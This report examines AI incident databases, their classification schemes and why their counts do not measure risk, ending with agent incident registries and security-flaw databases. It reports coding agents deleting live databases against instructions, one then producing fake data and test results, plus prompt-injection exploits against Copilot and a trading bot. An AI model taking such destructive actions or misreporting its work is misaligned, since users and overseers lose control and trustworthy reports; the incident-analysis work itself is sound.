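Some harms fall on society rather than on particular people. Incident 348 concerns a finding that YouTube recommended videos about election fraud disproportionately to people who already doubted the result. It isn't clear that any single viewer was harmed. The database includes such cases, but they are hard to compare with incidents that harm specific people, such as car crashes.

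The last problem is missing information, including whether AI was involved. Many titles in the database contain the word "purportedly" because nobody has proved that the video in the incident is AI-generated. If later reporting undermines the claim, editors may have to reclassify the entry or remove it. Even when an AI system's involvement is confirmed, claiming that it caused the harm means claiming to know what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe.

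Paeth and colleagues point out that compulsory reporting would only partly help. A developer may know little about how a customer modified its model, and the logs may be incomplete or gone. They suggest recording the uncertainty openly, as aviation and cybersecurity investigators do.

### Sorting the entries

The database hosts classification schemes that outside researchers apply to its incidents. CSET's scheme separates tangible harm, such as an injury or a financial loss, from intangible harm, such as a violation of rights. It also distinguishes harm that happened from near misses and issues. Annotators often disagreed about intangible harm, partly because it depends on social norms. Clearer definitions and examples reduced the disagreement but did not eliminate it.

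The other main scheme, Goals, Methods and Failures, describes the cause. Annotators record what the system was for, what technique it used and what technical fault led to the harm. They mark each answer as known or potential and keep the text that supports it. For the bankruptcy motion, an annotator could enter legal drafting as the known goal and a large language model as the potential method, since no source identifies the tool. This is a sensible way to use incomplete news reports, because later researchers can change a potential answer to a known one when better evidence appears. But the scheme is of little use for deepfake scams, because the technology works as the criminal intends and there is no technical fault to record.

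Both schemes are slow to apply. When Paeth and colleagues wrote, CSET's scheme had been applied to 214 incidents and Goals, Methods and Failures to 188, each less than a third of the database.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses language models to do this work faster. A model reads the reports for each incident and rates the severity of ten types of harm. It also assigns a cause, one of seven risk domains, one of 24 subdomains and a risk level under the EU AI Act. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study of how well this works. Two experts independently classified ten incidents, then discussed their differences and agreed on final labels. MIT compared the labels from eight models with the experts' final labels.

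The experts often disagreed. For ratings on an ordered scale, MIT measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so ratings of 1 and 4 count nine times as heavily as ratings of 2 and 3. Their kappa was 0.31 for severity and 0.56 for the EU risk level.

With the original instructions, several models matched or beat the experts' agreement on severity, cause and domain. The models did badly on the EU risk level, where four of the eight scored below zero, which is worse than chance. MIT then had Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, read the models' reasoning and propose five clarifications to the instructions. With all five added, Opus 4.6 matched or beat the experts' agreement on every scheme. It also gave the same answer on repeated runs 94 percent of the time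 on average, compared with 69 percent for the least consistent model.

This evidence is encouraging but weak. MIT improved the instructions using the same ten incidents on which it then measured the improvement, and on several of the schemes a single incident moves the score by ten percentage points. The comparison also favours the models, because MIT scored them against the labels the experts had agreed on after discussion but scored the experts against each other. Each expert's first answers would probably have matched the final labels better than they matched the other expert's first answers. MIT plans a larger study, with some incidents held back for testing.

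The severity score is the most worrying number. If two experts reading the same articles barely agree on how bad an incident was, a chart of severity over time deserves little trust, whether a person or a machine did the rating.

### Why the counts are not a failure rate

Stanford University's *AI Index 2026* reports 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55 percent. The database added 108 entries between November 2025 and January 2026, according to Atherton's roundup for those months, and 148 between May and July 2026. These counts cannot show that AI is becoming more dangerous.

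The number of incidents in the database, *N*, depends on how many incidents AI causes per unit of use (*r*), how much people use AI (*U*), and the share of incidents that reach the database (*s*).

*N* = *r* × *U* × *s*

The count rose by 55 percent between 2024 and 2025, but incidents per unit of use could have fallen, risen or barely changed. If the use of AI had doubled and *s* had stayed the same, the rate would have fallen by about 22 percent (1.55 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.78). If use had grown by only 20 percent, again with the same *s*, the rate would have risen by about 29 percent. If use had not grown but the editors had found a 50 percent larger share of incidents, the rate would have barely changed.

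Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, tested how far the counts can mislead. They used driverless cars because California requires companies testing them to report their collisions and mileage. From January 2019 to February 2025, the AI Incident Database recorded at most four driverless car incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The two monthly counts were barely correlated, with a coefficient of 0.12 out of a possible 1. Allowing for late news coverage raised it only to 0.20, which was not statistically significant.

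Some mismatch is unsurprising because the state counts minor bumps that no journalist would cover. But the database was little better than guessing for judging when driverless cars were becoming more or less dangerous. When Abraham and colleagues sorted each month into a phase, such as "rapid expansion", the database and the state records matched in 15.3 percent of months, compared with 9.7 percent expected by chance.

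The monthly number of car incidents in the database was roughly flat from December 2020 to November 2024, while incidents per million miles appeared to fall. The fall was not statistically significant, so it does not show that the cars became safer, but it illustrates how a flat count can hide a falling rate. Most kinds of AI have no measure of use equivalent to mileage. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues had to estimate use from the number of GitHub users who had bookmarked the software, which is weak evidence of how many people run it or why.

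Researchers have proposed that panels of experts judge whether a type of incident is rare, spreading or established, as health agencies do during an epidemic. They demonstrated this by reading the driverless car entries for signs of new deployments. The idea is reasonable, but the demonstration was not a blind test because the researchers had already analysed the state's crash data.

There is demand for such judgements. Early in 2026 a post on the database's blog said that deepfake fraud had become "a default business model". Four days later the *Guardian* reported that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale. McGregor lists the article among the database's achievements, but Abraham and colleagues, who include McGregor, treat it as a warning about how much weight the public will put on an informal blog post.

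### Late reports and deliberate searches

Delays also distort the counts. For driverless cars, the average delay between an event and its report was 170 days. For deepfakes since 2021, the median was one day. A count for the latest few months will therefore miss more of some types of incident than others, and will rise as editors add older cases. The database's public chart of reporting lag measures only the time from the event to the first published report. The editors may take months or years more to add the entry.

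Of the 148 entries added from May to July 2026, only about 55 concern incidents dated within those three months. One of the others concerns a wrongful arrest in Maryland in June 2021.

At least 15 of the 148 cases concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton explains that fake videos around its election led him to read the local press and then search for earlier cases. In the previous quarter, the AI Incident Database (2026) had added a similar group from the Balkans, including fake videos of Croatian public figures from 2023 and 2024. These searches improve the database by preserving cases that the international press ignored, but they make the quarterly totals a worse measure of harm. A chart by country would suggest a sudden crisis in Kosovo, when the increase came from a change in what the editor read.

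### What researchers have learned from the entries

The entries are more useful for studying how AI causes harm than how often it does so. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) traced the chain of events from the system's use to the harm in more than 200 incidents that CSET had already examined in depth, and identified six mechanisms. Because these incidents were not a random sample, Hoffmann then checked the mechanisms against 200 incidents drawn at random from the database.

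The table gives an example of each. The one about fake nude images is Hoffmann's, and the others are entries from May to July 2026 that seem to fit the definitions.

| Mechanism | How the harm arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer builds the system to do harm | Apps that make fake nude images |
| Misuse | A user turns a system to harm against the developer's intentions | Scammers use an AI picture of a lost dog to demand money |
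| Attack | Someone manipulates the system itself | A user reportedly gets a trading bot to send $200,000 in tokens with a Morse code prompt |
| AI failure | The system makes an error, malfunctions or is biased | A delivery robot reportedly fails to detect glass and hits a bus shelter |
| Failure of human oversight | The person and the system fail together | Florida police reportedly arrest the wrong man after a false face match |
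| Integration harm | The system does harm simply through its use in a particular setting | Dashcams allegedly collect truckers' biometric data without consent |

The categories overlap. The bankruptcy motion involved both an AI failure and a failure of oversight, and Hoffmann acknowledges that outsiders often cannot tell misuse from harm by design because they don't know who built the tool. The scheme is still helpful because each mechanism needs a different remedy. Better testing might reduce invented citations, but it would do nothing about an app designed to make fake nude images.

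Hoffmann also concludes that harm has so far correlated only weakly with how capable a model is, since many incidents involve simple systems built for one task. This is a fair criticism of laws that cover only the largest models, but it is weaker evidence about future risk. Simple systems have had more chances to fail because they have been in wide use for much longer, and the database cannot correct for that. Hoffmann's study also predates the break-ins by AI agents in 2026.

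*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) used the database to check whether developers anticipate the right problems. It examined about 460,000 model cards, the descriptions developers publish with their models on the Hugging Face website, and extracted about 3,000 distinct risks. It then compared these with the risks academic researchers discuss and with incidents from the database. Developers wrote mostly about technical problems such as bias, while researchers paid more attention to effects on society. Both groups said little about fraud and manipulation, which are common among the incidents.

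Scams and impersonation were also the largest group in the May to July batch, with 27 of the 148 entries. News coverage and deliberate searches probably inflate their share. But whatever the exact share, the incidents show that this type of harm happens regularly, and a developer who reads only other developers' model cards would rarely come across it.

*RealHarm* (2025) examined whether existing safeguards would have stopped real failures. It collected 68 publicly documented conversations in which a chatbot or similar system misbehaved, and added a corrected version of each, for 136 conversations in all. The pairs are useful because a good safeguard has to block the bad answer and let the corrected one through, whereas a filter that blocked everything would catch every failure but be useless.

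*RealHarm* tested current moderation systems and guardrails on the conversations and found significant gaps in their protection. This may be partly because misinformation was the most common hazard in the collection. A filter can detect an insult from the words alone, but it would need a company's refund policy to detect a false statement about it.

*RealHarm*'s sample is small and covers only text conversations that could harm the company running the system, most often by damaging its reputation. It leaves out most incidents involving deepfakes, robots or scams. The safeguards it tested date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may do better, and researchers could test them on the same 136 conversations.

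## The OECD monitor and a shared form for incident reports

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is far larger than the AI Incident Database, and software rather than an editor adds its entries. In early December 2026 the monitor listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards. The AI Incident Database's numbering had reached 1,618 by the end of July, according to Atherton (2026).

### How a news story becomes an entry

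The monitor starts from Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups articles about the same happening into "events". Each day, the OECD takes the events tagged with an AI concept, such as facial recognition or self-driving cars, which number about 1,000.

A small language model, GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each event and discards those that seem to involve neither an incident nor a hazard. The larger GPT-4o then checks the rest. The same models also classify each article from its own text, and the event gets the most common label. If the summary suggests an incident but two of the three articles describe only a hazard, the event is labelled a hazard. If no article describes an incident or a hazard, the monitor drops the event.

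A third model, o3-mini, writes the title, the summary and details such as the country and type of harm. It uses three articles from different outlets, chosen based on each outlet's ranking in its own country.

The monitor then has to work out whether it already holds the event. It turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For two embeddings *a* and *b*, it calculates their cosine similarity:

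cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. The monitor finds the ten existing summaries closest to the new one and uses o3-mini to determine whether any belongs with it.

This process runs daily on events between one and four days old. The OECD warns that an article published later will probably end up as a separate event. This affects legal cases most, because lawsuits and settlements often follow the harm by months or years. One entry dated 2 December 2026 covers Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books, which the company had agreed to in 2025. An editor at the AI Incident Database would have added that story to the existing entry.

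The OECD does not verify the news stories. It is also still relabelling entries from before November 2024, when it used older machine-learning methods, so long-term trends partly depend on how much it has relabelled.

### Why it is so large

The monitor listed about 16,133 entries when its newest was dated 29 June 2026 and about 17,991 when its newest was dated 29 September, an increase of roughly 20 a day. The rate rose to about 25 a day between then and early December. The AI Incident Database added fewer than two entries a day from May to July.

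Most of the difference probably comes from automation, since no small group of editors could read 1,000 events a day. Some comes from late articles that create duplicates, and the rest from a very broad use of the word "hazard".

Six of the nine entries dated 2 December on the OECD's page were hazards, and five of those reported somebody's warning. Elon Musk had said that AI could lead to human extinction, the Greek prime minister had warned students about deepfakes, and a British minister, a Swiss regulator and the NSA had warned about cyberattacks or weak encryption. Such stories would not qualify for the AI Incident Database because they describe no specific event in which an AI system did or nearly did harm. They barely fit even the OECD's own definition of a hazard, since Musk's interview, for example, is evidence of his opinion rather than of a system going wrong.

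The day before, the monitor had also labelled an AI-assisted attack on two Greek ministries as a hazard. Security staff stopped the attack before it did any damage, and an investigator could learn something from it. One day's entries are not a fair sample, but anyone using the hazard count would first have to separate near misses like this one from entries about speeches.

The OECD describes its monitor online as an "automated media discourse monitor", and it is most useful for tracking media coverage. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorted the monitor's stories into 14 themes, such as child safety, privacy and cyberattacks, and found that some were taking a growing share of coverage while others came and went or declined. That could help a regulator notice a new kind of scam early.

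The OECD also compares incidents and hazards with all AI news. At a conference in January 2026, the OECD (2026) reported that the number of incidents was rising but their share of AI events was stable. The monitor's page now shows the share falling. This comparison corrects for the press's growing interest in AI, but not for growth in the use of AI. The share would also fall if newspapers printed more stories about AI companies' stock prices.

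### AIAAIC's wider remit

AIAAIC stands for "AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies". Its repository began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI and became a public resource independent of government and industry, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. People review the submissions, as they do at the AI Incident Database. The AIAAIC repository held 1,009 incidents and 411 issues in September 2024, according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025).

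AIAAIC covers a wider range of subjects than the other two collections, including job losses, environmental damage and misleading marketing. It also includes algorithms and automation that would not usually be called AI. In its submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, AIAAIC expresses particular interest in cases where secrecy about a system contributed to a backlash. A council's refusal to explain how its software ranked housing applicants could therefore qualify before anyone had proved the ranking wrong.

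AIAAIC's remit is narrower in one respect because, as Sidhu and colleagues note, it defines an incident as an event that "becomes public". This definition excludes failures known only to the company. In practice, any collection that relies on the news excludes them too.

AIAAIC has also contributed to research on classification. Its Charlie Pownall worked with Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues on *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024), which used a large repository of incidents to develop categories of harm that campaigners and ordinary users could understand. The team refined the categories with experts and tested them on crowdsourced annotators.

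### The common reporting framework

Incident collections are hard to combine when they record different information. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) set out a shared list of questions for incident reports in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, written for the OECD. Governments could use the list for compulsory or voluntary reports and exchange the results, while deciding for themselves how to respond. The framework does not cover how to prevent an incident or repair the damage.

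Perset and colleagues began with 88 criteria from four sources: the monitor, the AI Incident Database, an OECD scheme for classifying AI systems and an OECD portal for product recalls. They kept the 10 criteria that appeared in at least three of the sources and added 19 that supplied other important details. Of the resulting 29, seven are mandatory:

- a title
- a description of the incident
- how the AI system is related to it
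- who is submitting the report
- supporting material
- severity
- type of harm

The optional questions include the date, the country, the system's name and version, and the organisation that developed or deployed it, so a valid report could omit all of these. Leaving them optional makes sense for a form that anyone can fill in, because a victim may not know which model a company uses. But it could make duplicates very hard to find. Perset and colleagues allow for this by letting each authority make more of the questions mandatory, and an authority that collects reports from companies would have little reason to leave them optional.

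Another optional question covers how widely the system is deployed, from a pilot project to use across several sectors or countries, but no question covers how many people use it or how often. Even if every country adopted the framework, researchers would need usage data from another source to calculate a failure rate from its reports.

The OECD planned to test the framework by letting the public submit reports to the monitor. According to its methodology page, that process is still in development.

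### One incident on different forms

Air Canada's website chatbot told a customer that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. He paid full fare, and the airline refused a refund. A tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him about C$812. All three public collections include the case.

The table shows how the passenger might have answered the OECD's questions and AIAAIC's.

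| Subject | OECD framework | AIAAIC form |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Date of first known occurrence (optional): the day of the chat | When it happened or escalated (required): the day of the chat or of the ruling |
| System | Name and version (optional): unknown. Organisation (optional): Air Canada | Name (optional): unknown. Organisation (required): Air Canada |
| Cause | Link between system and incident (required): direct cause | No separate question |
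| Harm | Type (required): economic. Severity (required): incident. Amount (optional): C$812 | Actual or potential impact (required): a customer overpaid for flights |
| Evidence | Supporting material (required): a copy of the chat | Links to trusted coverage or research (required): a news story about the ruling |

The largest practical difference between the two forms is in the evidence they accept. The OECD's version accepts uploaded files, so the passenger could have reported the chatbot on the day he discovered the mistake. AIAAIC asks for links to reliable published sources, so he would probably have had to wait for a journalist to write about it.

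The OECD's question about cause offers six answers, and the submitter may tick several. Three concern the system, which may have caused the incident directly, contributed to it or failed to act when it should have. The other three cover overreliance or deliberate misuse, human error, and failure to comply with the law. "Direct cause" fits the Air Canada case, but it doesn't show whether the chatbot invented the rule or repeated an outdated page that an employee forgot to delete. An engineer would fix these two faults in different ways.

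A company's report could settle the matter. *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), a follow-up to CSET's plan for a national system, proposed standard contents for compulsory reports. It lists five components: the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the surrounding context. Air Canada would describe a small financial loss to one customer, caused by a customer service chatbot that contradicted the airline's policy. The technical data would be the most valuable part, because it could include the chat log, the model version and the documents the chatbot could consult, whereas the passenger had only his side of the chat.

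Dixon and Frase count near misses as incidents, so an airline could also use their form if it noticed the false advice before any customer relied on it. By contrast, the EU AI Act would probably not require a report even of the actual loss, because it covers only "serious incidents", such as deaths and major disruption of critical infrastructure.

Sidhu and colleagues argue that conflicting definitions cause trouble because a definition determines who has to report. Different ways of classifying the same incident can coexist, since one may describe the cause and another the harm. By that reasoning, governments should first agree on the basic facts that every report contains, including the date and the system involved, and could leave the categories to researchers.

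### How organisations respond in public

Researchers can also use the three collections to study what happens after an incident. *When AI Fails, What's Next* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) covers 9,705 entries: 7,027 from the OECD's monitor, 1,478 from AIAAIC and 1,200 from the AI Incident Database. For each entry, a language model, GPT-5-mini, listed every follow-up action reported in one news article, then assigned up to five labels for the kinds of response involved.

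The model found no response in 2,803 entries. Such entries made up 35 percent of the OECD's entries but 5 percent of the AI Incident Database's. The model's instructions called for the same answer when an article did not describe an actual AI incident, so the gap may partly reflect the number of speeches and warnings in the monitor.

Popchanovska and colleagues based their labels on an MIT scheme with 23 types of safety measure, which its creators had drawn from 13 published frameworks. They added nine types that they found in the news. The table shows the share of classified entries with each of the main new labels, as a range across the three collections.

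| Response | Share of entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Legal or regulatory action | 33.5–44.6% | A judge fines lawyers who filed citations invented by ChatGPT |
| Investigation of the incident | 30.1–42.8% | Microsoft investigates after its AI researchers expose internal data |
| Restriction of the system or its use | 19.5–25.2% | OpenAI blocks ChatGPT in Italy after a regulator's order |
| Financial or market measure | 12.6–15.8% | Air Canada has to compensate its customer |
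| Avoidance or denial | 3.3–4.4% | A company insists it obeyed the law and refuses to remove a system |

The nine added types account for between 36.9 and 41.9 percent of all labels, depending on the collection. This share overstates how much the published frameworks miss in practice, because some of the additions only divide existing types more finely. For example, investigation supplies almost a quarter of the added labels, but the MIT scheme already covered incident response and auditing. The finding about courts and regulators is more convincing, because the MIT scheme did not treat their actions as separate measures.

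To check the labels, two people independently labelled 300 entries. Popchanovska and colleagues used the Jaccard index to measure agreement, dividing the number of labels two sets share by the number of distinct labels across both. If one person chose "investigation" and "legal action" and the other chose only "investigation", the index would be 1/2. Across the sample, it was 0.66 between the two people, and 0.76 and 0.81 between the model and each of them.

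This shows that the model was consistent, but not that it was right. Both the model and the people saw only the names of the labels, not their definitions. The model could also attach a response to the wrong incident. For example, it gave a "restriction" label to the entry about ChatGPT falsely saying that a Norwegian man had killed two of his sons, because the article mentioned that Apple had suspended an unrelated news tool.

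The study's main limit is that it covers only what the press reports. Lawsuits are public, but newspapers don't report when an engineer quietly retrains a model, so legal action probably looks more common than it is, and technical repair less common. Denial is also hard to count, because a company that stays silent rarely generates a story. Air Canada denied responsibility when it argued before the tribunal that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the study's written rules class this as litigation.

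The articles also do not establish that a company kept its promises. Popchanovska and colleagues counted announced plans alongside completed actions and left the question of which responses work to later research. The OECD's framework has an optional question about what a company did to stop the harm or prevent a repeat. If companies answered it, researchers could compare those steps with later reports about the same system, which they cannot do with news stories alone.

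## The Agent Incident Registry and databases of security flaws

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, was using a coding agent made by Replit. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a terminal or a browser. Replit's agent reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions to change nothing, and then produced fake data and test results.

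The AI Incident Database lists the Replit database deletion as Incident 1152, with the date, the companies involved, the people harmed and five news reports. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) gives a short, automatically generated summary. An engineer trying to prevent a repeat would also need to know whether the agent held a password that let it delete the database, whether any software enforced the code freeze or it was only an instruction in the chat, and whether the agent could run a destructive command without a person's approval.

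In April 2026 much the same thing happened to PocketOS, a platform for rental businesses. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding tool Cursor misinterpreted a routine task, and the outage lasted 30 hours. Without knowing what access each agent had, nobody can tell whether one safeguard would have prevented both deletions.

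### How the registry works

The Agent Incident Registry, which appeared in September 2026, has fields for these facts. To compile it, Kumar, HN and colleagues (*The Agent Incident Registry*, 2026) searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, researchers' write-ups, court records and the press. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records.

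Each record needs at least one source that the team retrieved and a word-for-word quotation establishing that the event happened. The team set aside 52 leads that lacked such support. It also excluded deepfakes, audits of biased output and most jailbreaks that only make a chatbot produce forbidden text. A record covers what triggered the agent, what it could do, how independently it acted, which safeguard applied, and whether the agent itself or a person relying on its output took the harmful step.

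The registry separates realised harm, in which a real party suffered a consequence, from demonstrated capability. The Replit deletion is realised harm. In June 2025 researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak a user's data without the user clicking on anything in it. The title of a later paper by Reddy and Gujral calls the flaw a "real-world" exploit, but the registry classes it as demonstrated capability because nobody documented harm to a customer.

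Under the evidence rule, a quotation proves that a source made a claim, but the claim may still be wrong. A second person checked all 487 records but could see the first person's labels, so the check doesn't show whether two people working separately would agree.

Kumar and colleagues also disclose a conflict of interest. They work for Anaconda, which sells security products for agents, and Enkrypt AI, the security company that hosts the registry, has joined Anaconda. The team planned a correction process independent of their employer, but it was not yet running when they froze the data for the study. To their credit, they spend much of the paper explaining why readers should not use their counts to show how dangerous agents are.

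### Why 38 percent is not a risk

Harm was realised in 184 of the 487 records, or 38 percent. The share depends almost entirely on how the event became public.

| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the field | 110 | 92 (84%) |
| Safety failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 (95%) |
| Vulnerability disclosure | 199 | 2 (1%) |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 (3%) |

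Of the 202 records of field attacks and safety failures, 179 involved harm, compared with 5 of the 285 records of disclosures and demonstrations. If researchers had published twice as many disclosures and demonstrations, with the same proportion involving harm, the overall share of records involving harm would have fallen to 24 percent (189 of 772) without any agent becoming safer.

People seldom publish accounts of attacks that a safeguard stopped, so failed attempts are mostly missing. The 179 in 202 therefore doesn't mean that attacks on agents usually succeed, either.

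One prolific website can change the figures. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, 81 (24 percent) involved realised harm. Removing the largest source, a security research site called Embrace the Red, excludes 75 records, none of which involved realised harm, and raises the share to 31 percent.

Autonomy may well make agents more dangerous, but this registry can't show it. In these 336 records, harm was realised in 8 percent of cases involving assistants and 54 percent of those involving fully autonomous agents. That gap is weak evidence for keeping a person in control, because the two groups contain different mixes of records. Disclosures and demonstrations make up 76 of the 83 assistant records, compared with 26 of the 59 for fully autonomous agents. Among field attacks and safety failures alone, harm was realised in 6 of 7 assistant records and 30 of 33 for fully autonomous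 agents, which is hardly a difference.

### Failures that an attack test leaves out

The records are more useful for checking what safety tests cover. Kumar and colleagues compared them with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. The tests combine 62 attacks with 17 tools that a user might ask an agent to use. In each test, the tool returns text containing the attacker's instruction, and the agent passes if it doesn't obey.

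All 1,054 InjecAgent tests involve an attacker, whereas the registry has 92 safety failures without one. An agent could resist every InjecAgent attack and still delete a customer's database while trying to help. The tests also correspond to only three of the registry's twelve settings: office assistants, browser agents and coding agents.

The figure of 92 somewhat exaggerates the gap. Subtracting the study's published subtotals shows that 44 of these failures involved physical systems that do not use generative AI, such as driverless cars, which are outside the scope of a test of software agents. In another 38, a generative agent acted, and 34 of those caused real harm, which is still a large group for an attack test to miss. InjecAgent was designed to test prompt injection, so a developer would be at fault for treating a good score as evidence of general safety.

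Kumar and colleagues suggest varying an agent's workload, its permissions and the state of the system it works on, without adding any hostile text. A test based on the Replit deletion could give an agent a broken program to repair, a code freeze and the ability to delete the database, then check whether the agent deletes it. The number of records reflects what people publish, so developers can't use it to decide which tests to write first, but a single well-documented failure is enough to justify a test.

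### Tracing a failure to its causes

The registry has suitable fields but often lacks the information to fill them. For 390 of the 487 records, its public sources do not show whether a safeguard worked, and the agent's level of access to its tools is unknown in all 487. Most of the missing facts are in company logs.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out which logs an investigator needs and what to look for in them. It adapts methods from aviation and other dangerous industries, where investigators trace an accident through a chain of causes instead of stopping at the last person to make a mistake. Its framework has three types of cause, which the table applies to the Replit deletion.

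| Type of factor | What it includes | A question about Replit | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Training, the developer's standing instructions, and the scaffolding (the code connecting the model to its tools) | Did the scaffolding check destructive commands? | Scaffolding logs and records of recent changes |
| Contextual | The task, the tools and the information available | Did the agent have more access than it needed? | The user's prompts, permissions and tool errors |
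| Cognitive | Errors in observing, understanding, deciding or acting | Did the agent overlook the freeze, misread it or ignore it? | The model's written reasoning and its commands |

"Cognitive" here means visible errors in behaviour and doesn't imply that an agent has a human-like mind. The three types often occur together, and each suggests a different fix. Replit could add a check on destructive commands, a customer could withhold the password, and the model's developer could train it to follow a freeze more reliably.

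Ezell and colleagues use the Copilot flaw as a case study. Public information shows that Copilot's filters let the malicious email through and allowed the data out, but not whether the model mistook the hidden instructions for the user's or recognised them as suspicious and followed them anyway. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but outsiders would need the logs, the model's reasoning and details of the patch to judge whether a similar email would still work.

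Even complete records may not show why an AI system failed. When an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025, OpenAI had all the records but could only suggest that several changes that each seemed beneficial had combined to cause the problem. A model's written reasoning can also differ from the process that produced its answer.

AI companies also delete logs. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic's default was to keep inputs and outputs for 30 days, and that Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements to store nothing. If a customer discovered an incident two months later, the logs could be gone. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping full logs for an initial period, and keeping them longer for riskier uses, such as agents that can spend money. Incident reports would contain redacted extracts, and investigators could ask for the rest. These recommendations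 would reduce users' privacy, because an agent's logs may contain their emails, location and browsing history.

In August 2026 an industry group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose members include Nvidia and Cisco, published a draft for a similar scheme called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). SAFE would analyse confidential reports of security incidents and near misses for recurring failures, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would preserve prompts, tool calls, permissions and credentials. They would send a first report within four business days, publish the basic facts within 30 days where appropriate and explain their repairs within 90 days.

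The draft also states that intent "does not determine whether an event is reportable," so a company would have to report an agent that attacked a real system even if the agent mistook it for a simulation.

An Nvidia executive told Axios that SAFE is modeled on NASA's aviation reporting system, and compared an agent's logs to a flight recorder. The comparison mixes the work of two agencies, since NASA collects voluntary reports and the National Transportation Safety Board examines flight recorders. SAFE would attempt both jobs without the board's power to demand evidence or the waiver of penalties that pilots get for reporting. Cybersecurity Dive notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had recently escaped tests and hacked other companies, do not belong to the alliance. Without them, SAFE would miss some of the most informative logs.

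### CVE, AVID and MITRE ATLAS

Security researchers have long kept records of software weaknesses, whether or not anyone has exploited them. The best known is Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public list that the American nonprofit MITRE operates. CVE gives each known software vulnerability a permanent number so that companies, researchers and scanning tools can refer to the same fault. The Copilot flaw, for example, is CVE-2025-32711. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026) presents the registry as "CVE for agent incidents", and the registry's records also have permanent numbers.

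| Collection | What a record describes | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Incident Registry | An event, attack campaign or demonstrated flaw involving an agent | Anyone, though reuse needs permission |
| CVE | A vulnerability in a particular product | Anyone |
| AVID | Evidence that a general-purpose AI system fails in some way | Anyone |
| MITRE ATLAS | A method of attacking AI, with defences and case studies | Anyone |
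| MITRE's AI Incident Sharing | A real incident, with identities removed | A group of trusted contributors |

CVE works best when a fault belongs to a particular product and its maker can release a patch. It works less well for AI when the same trick works on several companies' models, or when the problem is a model's tendency to do something harmful. The Replit deletion, for example, may not have come from a single faulty line of code that could be given a CVE number.

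People also disagree about which vulnerabilities count as AI vulnerabilities. In *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a report from the security company Trend Micro, Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues count 2,130 AI-related CVEs in 2025. Fluency Security's *State of AI Vulnerability 2025* (2025) counts 13. It covers only part of the year, but most of the difference must come from its much narrower definition, which leaves out secondary tools. A headline about a surge in AI vulnerabilities therefore means little without an explanation of what was counted.

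The nonprofit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance has run into the same problem with its AI Vulnerability Database (AVID). AVID's *Database* distinguishes a report, which documents one occurrence of a failure, from a vulnerability, which is a recurring failure. In *What's New in AVID*, Majumdar announced 277 new reports and a new focus on general-purpose AI, but said AVID would add no new vulnerabilities until the field agrees on what the word means.

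AVID was very small when *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) found 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports on its site. Much of the growth since then consists of imported entries. The 2026 list begins with dozens of existing CVEs, many of them ordinary software bugs such as memory faults in PyTorch, a library for building AI models. More than 50 consecutive reports come from automated scans of one Chinese model, Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905, with a separate report for each type of test.

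The size of AVID therefore does not show how many dangerous flaws exist. But the scans, unlike news stories, give a failure rate under the test conditions, because the tester knows how many times the model failed and passed. Another researcher can repeat the test on the next version of the model. AVID also covers failures that nobody intended, such as a language model that rated a neutral sentence about a film differently depending on the country it mentioned.

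MITRE ATLAS focuses on deliberate attacks. It groups techniques by what the attacker is trying to achieve and links them to defences and case studies. A security team could use it to plan an attack on its own agent and test the agent's defences. ATLAS also grades the evidence for each technique. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines the grade "feasible" as shown to work in a research or academic setting. The grading serves a similar purpose to the registry's distinction between demonstrated capability and realised harm.

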